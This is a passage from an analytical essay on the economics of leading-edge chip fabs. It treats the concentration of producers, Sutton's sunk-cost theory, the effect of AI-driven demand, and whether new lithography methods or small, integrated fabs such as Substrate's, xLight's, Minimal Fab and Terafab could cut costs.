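so a large producer has a lower average cost even if it has no other advantage. Take the $7 billion that Thompson and Spanuth's estimate implies for developing a process in 2017, and spread it over five years of production. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC's 2 nm capacity will reach about 90,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026, and that Intel's newest fab can reach 40,000.

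| Producer | Wafer starts per month | Development cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2 nm | 90,000 | About $1,300 |
| Intel, Fab 52 | 40,000 | About $2,900 |
| Hypothetical newcomer | 10,000 | About $11,700 |

Development costs more today, which widens the gap. TSMC also plans to expand its 2 nm capacity by 70% a year through 2028, which would lower its cost per wafer further.

Foundries can reach this scale because they combine the orders of many customers. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), argues that combining orders keeps expensive machines busy and spreads research costs over more wafers. ICLE concludes that the industry's concentration reflects efficiency and that a high market share is a temporary reward in a contest that firms repeat. This is an argument about competition policy. Even if ICLE is right,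 a government that wants to control AI hardware still has only a few producers to deal with at any given time.

### Could a larger market fail to bring in more firms?

The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why a larger market need not let in more of the small firms that fixed costs keep out.

Suppose first that technology fixes the cost of entry at F, and that N identical firms compete in a market with total sales of S. In a standard model of competition, each firm earns a profit of S/N² before paying F. Firms keep entering until this profit just covers F, so N = √(S/F). A market four times as large therefore supports twice as many firms.

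Now suppose that a firm can spend more to make a better product, and that customers prefer the best one. A larger market increases the reward for outspending rivals, so the cost of entry rises with the market. Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost, because the firms themselves determine its size and cannot recover the money if they leave. In a simple version of his model, a 1% improvement in quality raises the fixed cost by β%, and the number of firms satisfies

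*N + 1/N − 2 = β/2*

The size of the market does not appear in this equation. If β is 3, N is about 3.2, so there is room for three firms whether the market is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion. Each firm still spends S/N², so a market twice as large leads each firm to spend twice as much. (The value of 3 is only an illustration, since chipmaking has no agreed estimate of β.)

TSMC's capital spending has grown roughly in line with its sales, as this theory would predict. ICLE calculates that it has been about 30–50% of revenue since 2009. TSMC had revenue of $122 billion in 2025 and expects growth of just over 40% in 2026, so its planned 2026 spending of $60–64 billion would be about 35–37% of that year's revenue. This supports Sutton only weakly, because much of the money pays for more capacity, which any growing manufacturer needs. Customers' behavior is better evidence. Designers of AI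 chips moved from 4 nm to 3 nm together in late 2025 and 2026 and competed for scarce capacity there, according to TrendForce figures in LaPedus.

If Sutton's theory describes the industry even roughly, a collapse in demand for AI chips could lower fab costs without any new technology. Chipmakers would postpone buying expensive machines, and suppliers would have to charge less. But the collapse would also remove most of a newcomer's reason to build a fab.

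### From 25 firms to three

Thompson and Spanuth counted 25 firms with a leading-edge fab in 2002–2003 and four in 2014–2016. The table adds the approximate node for each period and the firms that LaPedus lists as starting production at 2 nm.

| Period | Newest node | Firms at the leading edge |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 130 nm | 25 |
| 2014–2016 | 16/14 nm | 4 (Intel, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries) |
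| 2018 | 7 nm | 3 (GlobalFoundries withdrew) |
| 2026 | 2 nm | 3 (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) |

The three remaining firms are very unequal. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC earned over 17 times as much as Intel in 2025 from processes that use EUV. TrendForce describes 3 nm production as temporarily dependent on a single supplier.

A simple model can show how much of this decline cost explains. Suppose that firms can invest a constant share of leading-edge revenue in staying at the leading edge. Then

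*number of viable firms = investable share × leading-edge revenue ÷ yearly cost of keeping up*

and the number of firms rises or falls with the ratio of revenue to cost. If costs grow by 11% a year and revenue by 6%, the ratio shrinks by 4.5% a year and halves in about 15 years. Thompson and Spanuth use 13% for costs, including process development, and 5% for revenue, which halves the ratio in about nine and a half years.

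Starting with 25 firms in 2002–2003, the model predicts that about 14 would remain after 13 years with the first pair of growth rates and about 10 with the second, but only four did. More firms left than rising costs alone required. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that the average firm's market share grew by 14% a year, which, together with market growth, more than made up for the 13% rise in costs.

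Outsourcing probably accounts for some of the difference. A company could stop building fabs, buy wafers from a foundry, and keep selling its own chips. Rising costs made outsourcing attractive, but it also required capable foundries and standard design software that let the two sides work together. Rising costs are therefore a better explanation for the decline in the number of producers than for the size of that decline.

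Thompson and Spanuth also projected their trends forward and found that the leading edge would come to support only one manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032. They did not expect this to happen, but used the projection to argue that the trends could not continue. They thought chipmakers would have to release new nodes more slowly. Since then, revenue has grown much faster than they assumed.

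### Has the AI boom brought in new producers?

Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, 41% more in dollars than a year earlier. Processes of 7 nm and below brought in 79% of its wafer revenue. If leading-edge revenue grew by 41% while the cost of keeping up grew by 11%, the model's ratio of revenue to cost rose by 27% in one year. That would undo about five years of decline, and a market with room for exactly three firms would have room for almost a fourth.

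No fourth firm has appeared at the leading edge. With government support, Japan's Rapidus and several Chinese chipmakers are trying to catch up. The largest private plan is Terafab, a Texas project by Tesla and SpaceX. It would cost $55 billion at first and as much as $119 billion in total, according to a SpaceX filing that LaPedus cites. Intel has joined the project, so it may add capacity without adding an independent producer.

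Most of the new capacity comes from TSMC, which now builds or converts nine fab phases a year, up from an average of four. It can expand faster than a newcomer can start, because it can convert old lines and apply what it learns at one fab to all the others.

One explanation for the lack of entry is that the market is still small relative to the cost. TSMC's 2, 3 and 5 nm processes brought in 69% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*. If wafers made up 84% of total revenue, as in 2025, these processes earn about $108 billion a year. American chip companies together invest about 30% of revenue in research and capital equipment, according to ICLE, and at that rate $108 billion would support $32 billion of investment a year. A firm that builds one $25–35 billion fab every two and a half years and spends as much on research as TSMC did in 2024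 ($6.4 billion) needs about $16–20 billion a year. The market could therefore support between 1.6 and 2 such firms, compared with about one at 2025 revenue.

This estimate is rough and leaves out Samsung's and Intel's revenue, but it suggests why the two companies find it so hard to stay at the leading edge. Both can draw on other businesses, such as Samsung's memory chips and Intel's processors, and the US government has bought a stake in Intel.

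Another explanation is how long it takes to enter the market. A fab takes several years to build, and designers commit to a manufacturer one to three years before production. A company that decided to enter in 2024 would barely be selling chips now. An entrant also has to predict demand for the years after its fab opens. Zavier Wong, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), warns that any decision by AI companies to slow their spending would quickly affect chipmakers.

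Two years of fast growth is not enough to distinguish these explanations from Sutton's. If delay is the main obstacle and demand stays high, new producers should appear around 2030. If Sutton's mechanism is the main reason, TSMC and its rivals will keep raising the cost of competing, and there will still be about three firms however large the market becomes.

### Does the rise have to end?

Fab costs cannot grow faster than the world economy forever. One version of this argument online starts from a TSMC fab that cost $17 billion in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. If the cost of a fab doubles every four years and world output doubles every 25, a single fab would cost as much as the whole world produces in a year by about 2080.

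The date depends heavily on the growth rate. Since 1980 the price of a new fab has doubled only every 6.3 years, which moves the date to the 2120s. That calculation still compares fab prices that include inflation with economic growth that excludes it. If fab prices instead grow at about 9% a year, their inflation-adjusted rate since 2002, the date moves to the 2160s.

The industry's own revenue sets a much earlier limit. A $30 billion fab costs a little over a quarter of the $108 billion that TSMC now earns each year from its most advanced processes. If fab costs grow by 11% a year and this revenue by 6%, one fab would cost a full year's revenue by the mid-2050s, and investors would refuse to pay long before then.

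Neither limit implies that fabs will become cheaper. Their cost could level off just below a ceiling, or keep rising as long as it rises no faster than revenue. A fall in cost would need a separate cause, such as a cheaper way to print patterns or a fab that is economical at a smaller scale.

A plateau, in which TSMC and its rivals stopped moving to new nodes, would give a newcomer a fixed target to reach. But the newcomer would also compete with more fabs that were already fully depreciated, because slower progress keeps old fabs in use for longer, as *Economics after Moore's Law* points out.

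## Could a new way of printing chips make fabs much cheaper?

Lithography is an obvious place to look for savings, because its machines are the most expensive in a fab and only one company makes the EUV machines that print the finest layers. Several start-ups and laboratories are trying to replace all or part of an EUV machine. Substrate, a San Francisco company, makes the boldest promise. It expects to produce leading-edge wafers for about $10,000 instead of $100,000. But printing is only one part of making a chip, which limits how much even a perfect machine could save.

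### How much could cheaper printing save?

Let L be lithography's share of the cost of a finished wafer, and suppose a new machine makes lithography k times cheaper. The wafer then becomes cheaper by

*L × (1 − 1/k)*

If lithography accounts for 30% of a wafer's cost and becomes ten times cheaper, the wafer's cost falls by 27%. If lithography were free, the wafer's cost would fall by 30%. For cheaper lithography alone to make the wafer ten times cheaper, lithography would have to account for at least 90% of the wafer's cost.

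The 30% is an assumption, since chipmakers do not publish the share. Sacra's *Substrate targeting $100B wafer equipment market* puts the lithography market at about $25 billion a year and gives a 2025 forecast of $110.8 billion for all wafer-fab equipment. As a rough check, those figures make lithography about 23% of spending on machines. That share covers both old and new kinds of fab, and a leading-edge fab may well spend a larger share.

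The same reasoning applies to the price of a fab. If machines account for 70–80% of that price and lithography for 23% of spending on machines, lithography makes up 16–18% of the total. If lithography machines fell to a tenth of today's price, a $30 billion fab would then be $4–5 billion cheaper.

A sharper machine could also save money outside lithography. If one exposure replaces several, the fab avoids the extra steps of multiple patterning. With M as the share of wafer cost spent on those steps, the total saving is

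*L × (1 − 1/k) + M*

With L at 30% and k at 10, M would have to be 23% to halve the cost of a wafer and 63% to cut it tenfold. The best available estimate is a total saving of only 25%, on the most favourable assumptions. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025) calculated it for Substrate's machine in a 5 nm-class process in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, an analysis by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, and they expected a similar result at 2 nm. They presume that most of the saving comes from cheaper exposures and the end of multiple patterning, so M must be smaller than 25%.

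### How Substrate's machine is supposed to work

Substrate announced its machine in October 2025. The company had raised $100 million at a valuation of over $1 billion, according to *US startup Substrate announces chipmaking tool that it says will rival ASML* (Cherney, 2025). It plans to use the machine in its own American fabs to make chips for other firms, with large-scale production from 2028, according to *U.S. Startup Substrate Unveils X-Ray Lithography to Rival ASML* (TrendForce, 2025). It does not intend to sell the machine.

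The light comes from a particle accelerator small enough to fit in a factory. Radio waves in a series of metal chambers push electrons to nearly the speed of light. The electrons pass between magnets with alternating poles, which bend their path back and forth and make them give off intense X-rays. Most materials absorb X-rays, so the mirrors that guide the light to the wafer have to reflect it at a very shallow angle. Substrate has not disclosed the wavelength, but Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* gives a guess of 1 to 10 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV.

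It is unclear whether the machine uses a mask. The heise article *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* notes that Substrate never mentions one, which could mean a narrow beam writes the pattern directly onto the wafer. Tom's Hardware raises the same possibility and considers direct writing far too slow for mass production.

If the machine works, it would make lithography equipment much cheaper to buy. Patel and colleagues put its cost at about $40 million, compared with $400 million for a high-NA EUV machine. A later report by 莊, *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一*, gives the company's own figure as $50 million. Substrate also claims that the machine is cheap enough to print every layer of a chip, including the coarse ones that fabs now print with older equipment.

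### What Substrate has shown

Substrate has released a few images and a short list of measurements. In the table below, pitch is the distance from the start of one feature to the start of the next, and overlay is how far a layer may be out of line with the layer beneath it.

| Measure | Substrate's figure | Comparison | Source of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature | 12 nm | 13–16 nm with ordinary EUV in production | Tom's Hardware |
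| Gap between the ends of two lines | 13 nm | 25 nm with one ordinary EUV exposure | Tom's Hardware |
| Pitch of lines | 36 nm | About 28 nm at best with one ordinary EUV exposure | Patel and colleagues |
| Pitch of contact holes | 30 nm | None given | |
| Overlay | 1.6 nm or less | 0.9 nm on ASML's latest EUV machines | Patel and colleagues |
| Variation in feature size across the wafer | 0.25 nm | 0.7 nm on an ASML EUV machine | Patel and colleagues |
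| Variation between neighbouring features | 1.5 nm or less | None given | |
| Roughness of line edges | 1 nm or less | None given | |

Patel and colleagues regard the line ends and contact holes as comparable to high-NA EUV. The lines themselves are less impressive, because they are 12 nm wide with 24 nm gaps, a pitch of 36 nm, and the coming nodes need about 20–22 nm. Substrate may not have been trying for the smallest possible pitch, so the images do not show whether its machine could print lines that close together.

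The 1.6 nm overlay is too loose for the most demanding layers. Patel and colleagues use the rule of thumb that overlay should be about a tenth of the feature size, which here means 1.2 nm. They also could not tell whether the 1.6 nm figure holds between two machines. A fab needs it to hold because successive layers of a wafer often go through different machines.

Patel and colleagues say the 0.25 nm variation across the wafer is smaller than chipmakers can normally measure, but Tom's Hardware finds the contact holes in one published image rather uneven. Both could be right, because the average hole size may be the same everywhere on the wafer while neighbouring holes still differ by up to 1.5 nm. Those local differences matter because one badly undersized hole can ruin a chip.

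Some outside sources support the company's claims. The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an expert on X-ray beams, told Cherney that Substrate's staff know what they are doing. IO+ reports that they were printing repeatable patterns on a silicon wafer by early 2024. Patel and colleagues heard from several contacts that the machine is genuine. Their firm has worked with Substrate since 2022, which makes it a less independent judge, though the analysts themselves did not have the confidential information from that work. Reuters could not verify the company's claims.

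The harshest critic is Fox Chapel Research, whose report likens the venture to a fraud. According to Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized*, Fox Chapel calls the printed patterns starter-grade, finds none of the usual lithography equipment in photographs of the laboratory, and objects that the founders have no background in semiconductors. The founders' background has little bearing on whether the machine prints 12 nm features. The exposures at national laboratories make it less likely that the results were simply made up, but those laboratories have their own large accelerators, so work done there is weak evidence that a compact one would work.

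Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, doubts Substrate's business prospects more than its physics. Industry experts told him the company had something promising, but he describes it as part of one process step among thousands. He recalls that EUV took 29 years from when he began working on it in 1988 to displace older lithography in leading-edge fabs. He also argues that chipmakers have already chosen their machines for the coming nodes, that the next opening is in 2030, and that a supplier aiming for it would have needed to be shipping early production machines in late 2025.

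That last objection matters less for a company that builds its own fabs, since it does not have to fit into TSMC's schedule. But it must develop the rest of the process itself, so the objection about thousands of other steps becomes more serious. Patel and colleagues think that, if everything goes well, Substrate needs two years to mature a process, one for customers to design chips and one to increase production, which would take it to late 2029. Experts cited by 莊 in May 2026 expected at least five more years.

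### From $100,000 to $10,000 a wafer

The $100,000 wafer price in Substrate's promise is the company's own projection for 2030. PhoneArena gives the current price of a 2 nm wafer as $30,000, so a $10,000 wafer would cost a third of today's price rather than a tenth.

The projected wafer price looks high. To rise from $30,000 in 2025 to $100,000 in 2030, it would have to grow by 27% a year, more than twice as fast as the price of a new fab has grown since 1980. Substrate also expects a fab to cost about $50 billion by 2030, double the $25 billion that PhoneArena gives for today. If wafer prices also doubled, they would reach only $60,000.

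If the seller's percentage margin stayed the same, the 25% saving that Patel and colleagues calculate would cut the price of a $30,000 wafer to $22,500 and that of a $100,000 wafer to $75,000. Patel and colleagues also list a more modest promise from Substrate, to make wafers at half the existing cost. According to IO+, its founder, James Proud, told the American vice-president in March 2025 that his process might halve the cost of chips. A 50% saving would still be twice what Patel and colleagues calculate in their most favourable case.

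However, a foundry can also lower its price by accepting less profit. At TSMC's overall gross margin of 67.7%, a wafer that sells for $30,000 would cost about $9,700 to make, so TSMC could slightly undercut Substrate's target by selling at cost. The true cost of a 2 nm wafer is probably higher, because TSMC's margin is an average that includes fabs it has already written off. TSMC also equips new lines partly with machines it already owns.

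Substrate has neither advantage. At $10,000 a wafer, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would bring in $12 billion over the five years in which its owner writes it off. The fab would have to cost less than that to leave money for materials, labour, power and research, but press estimates for a fab of this size start at $25 billion. Cheaper lithography closes only $4–5 billion of the gap. Substrate plans to invent other parts of the process where it cannot buy something suitable, and most of the promised saving would have to come from those inventions.

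### What stands between a test wafer and a working fab

A cheaper machine saves money only if it is fast enough. ASML's current EUV machines expose about 220 wafers an hour, according to 陳 in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*, and cost about $235 million each, according to Tom's Hardware. A $40 million machine would have to expose more than 37 wafers an hour to print a layer at a lower capital cost. If ASML reaches its goal of 330 wafers an hour by 2030 and its machine's price stays the same, the threshold rises to 56. The claims that Patel and colleagues list don't include throughput, a defect rate or the number of wafers.

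Short wavelengths cause random defects that better engineering cannot fully remove. A photon carries about 92 electronvolts at 13.5 nm and about 190 at 6.5 nm, so the same dose of energy delivers about half as many photons at 6.5 nm. The number that lands on any one spot varies by chance, and the relative variation grows as the average number, N, shrinks (in proportion to 1/√N). Halving the photons raises this variation by about 40%, so more contact holes fail to open and more neighbouring lines merge. The fab can restore the number of photons by doubling the dose, but that requires a brighter source or a slower machine.

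X-rays also blur the pattern. A photon knocks an electron loose in the resist, the light-sensitive coating, and this electron frees others that travel a short distance before changing the coating. The more energetic the photon, the farther they spread. Some X-rays pass through the resist and can damage the transistors underneath. Substrate needs new resists because manufacturers developed today's for EUV. If it uses masks, they must survive X-rays.

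Some forms of multiple patterning would also remain useful even with a sharper machine. In one common version, the fab deposits a thin film along the sides of a printed line and uses that film as the pattern. The film's thickness sets the width of the final feature, and a fab can control thickness very precisely. Patel and colleagues note that this can give smoother lines than a single exposure, so a chipmaker might keep the extra steps to improve yield.

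Lower yield could cancel the saving from cheaper wafers. If wafers cost 25% less but the share of working dies drops from 70% to 52.5%, each working die costs the same as before.

An established chipmaker would also face the cost of requalifying its process, which means proving that chips made with the new machine work as well and last as long as the old ones. Any change in how a layer prints can require changes to etching and to the layers above. According to Patel and colleagues, the industry is so afraid of setbacks that fabs still use yellow light in lithography areas, decades after it stopped being necessary. The cost of lost production may explain this fear. By their figures, an EUV machine that costs $225 million helps to make more than $650 million worth of wafers a year, so if a change of machine stopped that production for 18 weeks, the lost sales would equal the price of the machine.

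### One laser for many EUV machines

xLight, a Californian company founded in 2021, wants to replace only the light source. ASML's machines make EUV light by firing a laser at falling droplets of tin, 50,000 times a second, until they become a hot plasma. The process turns only a few thousandths of the electricity into useful light, and the tin dirties the mirrors. xLight would instead use a free-electron laser. This also sends fast electrons between alternating magnets, but over a long enough path that the light pushes the electrons into tight bunches, which then emit in step and produce a far stronger beam. One laser outside the fab would supply up to 20 lithography machines.

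The light source accounts for about 15% of an EUV machine's material cost, according to 陳, so the larger gain would have to come from speed. xLight claims that its laser would raise productivity by 50% in existing fabs and double it in new ones. Since lithography makes up 30% of wafer cost, this would cut wafer cost by at most 10% in existing fabs and 15% in new ones, before counting the cost of the laser. ASML also plans a 50% increase, from 220 to 330 wafers an hour, without an accelerator.

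陳 gives the laser's theoretical output as about 5 kilowatts. Twenty machines sharing that would get 250 watts each, less than half the 600 watts that ASML's current sources produce. If that figure is right, a fab could have a brighter source or a widely shared one, but not both, unless xLight builds a more powerful laser.

In June 2026 the United States government signed a final award of $150 million for xLight to build and demonstrate a prototype, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). Converge Digest gives the site as Albany, New York, and xLight aims to have a prototype that can connect to production machines by 2028. Patel and colleagues reported that xLight had exposed no wafers by October 2025.

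xLight depends on ASML, which would have to redesign machines that it builds around its own source. ASML's chief executive confirms that the companies are working together on a demonstration but calls it a long journey. In September 2026 ASML turned down accelerator technology backed by Elon Musk and stayed with plasma sources of 1,000 watts, as reported by Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*.

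Other accelerator projects are at an earlier stage. Inversion Semiconductor claims that its design could offer a shorter wavelength and higher throughput than EUV (Li, 2026, *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*). German and French researchers have shrunk the accelerating part of a free-electron laser about a thousandfold by using plasma waves to accelerate the electrons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Take a Major Step Toward Smaller, Cheaper Free-Electron Lasers* reports stable operation at 272 nm, twenty times the wavelength of EUV. The team next aims to produce EUV light for inspecting chips, which needs much less power than printing them.

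### Pressing the pattern into the wafer

Nanoimprint lithography stamps a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it. A machine spreads a liquid resist on the wafer, presses a patterned stamp into it, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the stamp off. This eliminates the EUV source and mirrors, and one press can form features that would otherwise take several exposures.

The Japanese company Canon put a nanoimprint machine for chipmaking on sale in October 2023. It claimed a smallest line width of 14 nm, enough for the 5 nm node, and its chief executive said the price would have one digit fewer than an EUV machine's. In September 2024 Canon shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium. Canon is much further along than Substrate or xLight, since customers can already buy its machine. But the shipment does not show that the machine is ready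 for volume production, because a research site does not need the yield or speed of a volume fab.

Nanoimprint's main weakness is that the stamp touches the wafer. A particle caught between them can damage the stamp, which then repeats the flaw in every later impression. The stamp's pattern is also the same size as the finished one, whereas EUV optics shrink the mask's pattern, along with any errors in it, at least fourfold. Memory chips suit nanoimprint better than processors do because they contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones. Memory accounts for much of an accelerator's component cost, so success with memory chips could still matter for AI hardware.

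The Chinese start-up Prinano makes a larger claim, that nanoimprint cut its costs by 90%, as reported in *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* (Uko, 2026). Prinano made photonic chips, which guide light instead of switching currents, on eight-inch wafers. The channels in such chips are typically hundreds of nanometres wide, so the result is little evidence of whether the method could print a processor with features of 12 nm.

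### Writing with electrons or atoms

An electron beam can draw features of a few nanometres straight onto a wafer without a mask, but it is slow because it has to write the spots one at a time. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 700 trillion spots measuring 10 nm by 10 nm. At 100 million spots a second, a beam would need 82 days to write one layer, while an EUV machine needs about 16 seconds.

Using many beams at once speeds up the writing, and heise reports that the machines that make lithography masks already have hundreds of thousands of them. But electrons repel one another, so adding more current blurs the pattern. After more than 20 years of development, the method is still too slow for mass production, according to heise. Eliminating masks would also save little on each copy of a popular AI chip, because the maker can spread the price of one mask set over many wafers.

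Multibeam, a Californian maker of such machines, is concentrating on packaging, where the wiring is much coarser than on the chips themselves. In July 2026 it announced a letter of intent with the United States government for $140 million of research funding (Multibeam, 2026). The project is meant to create denser connections between chips, including in systems with hundreds of small dies. It would not make a leading-edge fab cheaper, although better packaging could make chips from older fabs more useful.

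Beams of atoms avoid the repulsion because atoms carry no charge. Lace Lithography, a Norwegian start-up, is developing a method that sends helium atoms through a mask onto the wafer. Atoms cannot pass through solids, so the mask's pattern must be made of holes, and the centre of a ring-shaped hole would have no support. The method is still at the laboratory stage, far from a test of cost per wafer.

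### EUV with fewer mirrors

In 2024 Tsumoru Shintake, a physicist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, proposed an EUV machine with simpler optics. In a conventional machine, light bounces off about ten mirrors on its way to the wafer. If each mirror absorbs 40% of the light, 0.6% reaches the wafer. Shintake's design uses four mirrors, which would let through 13%, about twenty times as much. The machine could therefore use a much weaker light source and much less electricity. It would also need fewer mirrors, which have to be polished extremely precisely.

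Shintake tested the design in optical simulations and has not printed wafers with it. A manufacturer would still have to make the remaining mirrors almost perfectly. The wafer would also need the same resists, etching and cleaning, so the design's savings are limited in the same way as those from any other method of making exposures cheaper.

### Who would receive the savings?

Substrate's machine would lower costs only for Substrate. The company could pass the savings on to its customers, but TSMC charges $30,000 for a wafer, so Substrate could charge $25,000 and keep the rest of the savings. There would then be one more producer of advanced chips, located in the United States and subject to its laws.

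xLight would sell to ASML's customers, and mainly to the biggest ones. A laser that feeds 20 machines suits a company that can fill a site with them, and 20 is nearly half of all the EUV machines ASML supplied in 2025. A newcomer with three or four would have to carry the cost of the laser almost alone. ASML could also take part of the gain by charging more for faster machines.

Canon's machines could cut costs for any buyer that can obtain an export licence. Shintake's optics could also cut costs if a company turned them into a product. These two are the candidates most likely to lower the entry cost, but no one has demonstrated a way to mass-produce leading-edge logic chips with either.

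Price is secondary for a producer that cannot buy from ASML. Uko's report suggests that Prinano's process may help Chinese firms get around American export restrictions, and Patel and colleagues expect Substrate's technology to attract spies and imitators, as EUV has. A printing method that avoided every ASML part could let such a producer enter the market even if its wafers cost twice as much as TSMC's.

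## Could smaller, more automated or more standard fabs bring costs down?

Cheaper lithography would not lower most of a fab's costs. Other proposals are meant to lower the remaining costs while keeping existing printing methods. Engineers could shrink the fab, put every production step on one site, automate more of the work or copy a proven design. Costs might also fall without these changes if chips stop improving and old equipment stays useful for longer.

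### Fabs with half-inch wafers

Japan's Minimal Fab is a serious attempt to shrink the whole factory. AIST, a national research institute, developed it around a wafer 12.5 mm (about half an inch) across. Each machine is 294 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 1,440 mm high, roughly the size of a narrow cupboard (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016, *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product*). The wafer sits in a sealed container, so the building needs no cleanroom.

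The price of a mini fab starts at $5.8 million, according to SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020). Nanoindustry puts a conventional fab for 300 mm wafers at $5–10 billion, about a thousand times as much.

The chips are far simpler than AI accelerators. According to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, the exposure machine forms the pattern with an array of tiny mirrors instead of a mask. Such arrays usually use light with a wavelength of around 400 nm, which limits features to hundreds of nanometres, as in chips from the mid-1990s or earlier. Frost & Sullivan also says that users sometimes send wafers to a conventional fab for deposition.

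Actual uses match these limits. Japan's space agency used the system to make prototype circuits for spacecraft (JAXA, *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System*, 2019). The manufacturer markets it for trial devices and short runs (Yokogawa, *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*). According to Shen's *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent*, the Japanese government has also revived the half-inch technology for teaching.

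### Why a cheap fab does not make cheap chips

SemiMedia compares the Minimal Fab, which uses half-inch wafers, with a TSMC site that costs up to $10 billion and processes over 100,000 large wafers a month. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 576 half-inch wafers, so a $5.8 million Minimal Fab would have to finish about 33,000 wafers a month, or one every 78 seconds around the clock, to match the TSMC site's investment per unit of wafer area processed. With one exposure machine and ten layers per chip, it would have less than eight seconds for each exposure, including loading.

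A large AI accelerator die takes up around 800 mm², so it would not fit on a half-inch wafer, which has an area of about 123 mm².

AIST nonetheless claims that its system cuts manufacturing costs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That could be true for very small orders, because a fab without masks avoids a cost that large orders spread over many chips. If a set of masks costs $1 million, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip in an order of 100, but only ten cents in an order of ten million.

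Small fabs with full-size wafers have a different problem. In 2001, Japanese engineers found that most machines could process far more wafers than a small fab needed, so the owner paid for idle capacity, according to Solid State Technology's *Japan explores the minifab manufacturing model*. The machines also used 1.5 times as much electricity per batch as in a large fab.

A small fab today would also leave an EUV machine underused. Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers a month and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. A machine that exposes 220 wafers an hour would finish the work in 91 hours and stand idle for about seven-eighths of the month.

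Better scheduling recovers some of the loss. Okumura and Mitsutake (2001), in *Minifab key to low-cost chip production*, proposed software that stops machines from drawing their peak power at the same time. In their simulations, each batch needed less than half the electrical capacity that fabs usually set aside for it. This makes the power supply cheaper to build but doesn't solve the problem of idle machines.

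### A factory that makes fabs

The American start-up Atomic Semi, renamed Fab2 in 2026, wants to mass-produce small fabs. The chip architect Jim Keller founded it in 2022 with Sam Zeloof, who as a teenager made chips with features of about 300 nm in his parents' garage. The company makes all its own tools, down to the pumps and valves, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. It reportedly raised $15 million in 2023, in a round led by OpenAI's start-up fund.

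Fab2 promises prototypes within hours, while a wafer at a conventional foundry can spend months in production. It writes patterns with an electron beam. At 100 million 10 nm spots a second, the beam would take about 22 hours to write one layer of an 800 mm² accelerator die. Tom's Hardware concludes that the method suits only prototypes and small runs.

Quick prototypes could still lower the cost of entry a little if they let a newcomer train engineers and test designs cheaply. They would help much less with developing a production process, since a recipe tuned for one set of machines must be retuned for another. The more radical part of Fab2's plan is to produce identical fabs in large numbers, so that each costs less than the last. Mass production has lowered the cost of other products this way, including solar cells, but Fab2 has not yet shown that it can do the same for fabs that can make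 advanced chips.

### Everything under one roof

Terafab, the Texas project of Tesla and SpaceX, takes the opposite approach. Elon Musk wants one site to make masks, logic chips and memory, and to package and test the chips. He claims that no other facility does all of this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. Engineers could make a chip, test it, correct the mask and try again without shipping wafers between sites. *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026) reports that the project aims to cut the development cycle for a new chip from 6–9 months to a few weeks.

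One roof would save only part of that time. Shipping takes days, while a wafer spends months inside the fab, much of it waiting for machines. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and processing times,

*average wait = processing time × u ÷ (1 − u)*

where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 90% use, a wafer waits nine times as long as the machine takes to process it, and at 70% only 2.3 times as long. But a fab that runs its machines at 70% instead of 90% needs 29% more of them for the same output. With $21 billion of machines, the extra ones would cost $6 billion. A faster fab can therefore be a more expensive one.

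Japan's Rapidus has accepted a version of this trade-off. It processes wafers one at a time at every step instead of in batches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, expects this to shorten production times but use the machines less efficiently. The trade-off may be worthwhile for a newcomer because the company gets results from each experiment sooner.

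### What Terafab would cost

Terafab's budget has changed several times, and the figures cover different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Project as announced in March 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| $16.8 billion | First phase | Office of the Texas Governor |
| $55–119 billion | Up to four phases | Manufacturing Dive |
| About $225 billion | Spending over five years, estimate by the bank UBS | 赵 |
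| $4–5 trillion | Enough fabs for chips that draw 1 terawatt, made each year | Tom's Hardware |

*Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), from the Office of the Texas Governor, gives the figure for the first phase, and Manufacturing Dive cites the range for the full project. The first phase would cost less than the $25–35 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for a single 2 nm-class fab module, so at normal prices its budget cannot cover a complete leading-edge fab, let alone memory and packaging.

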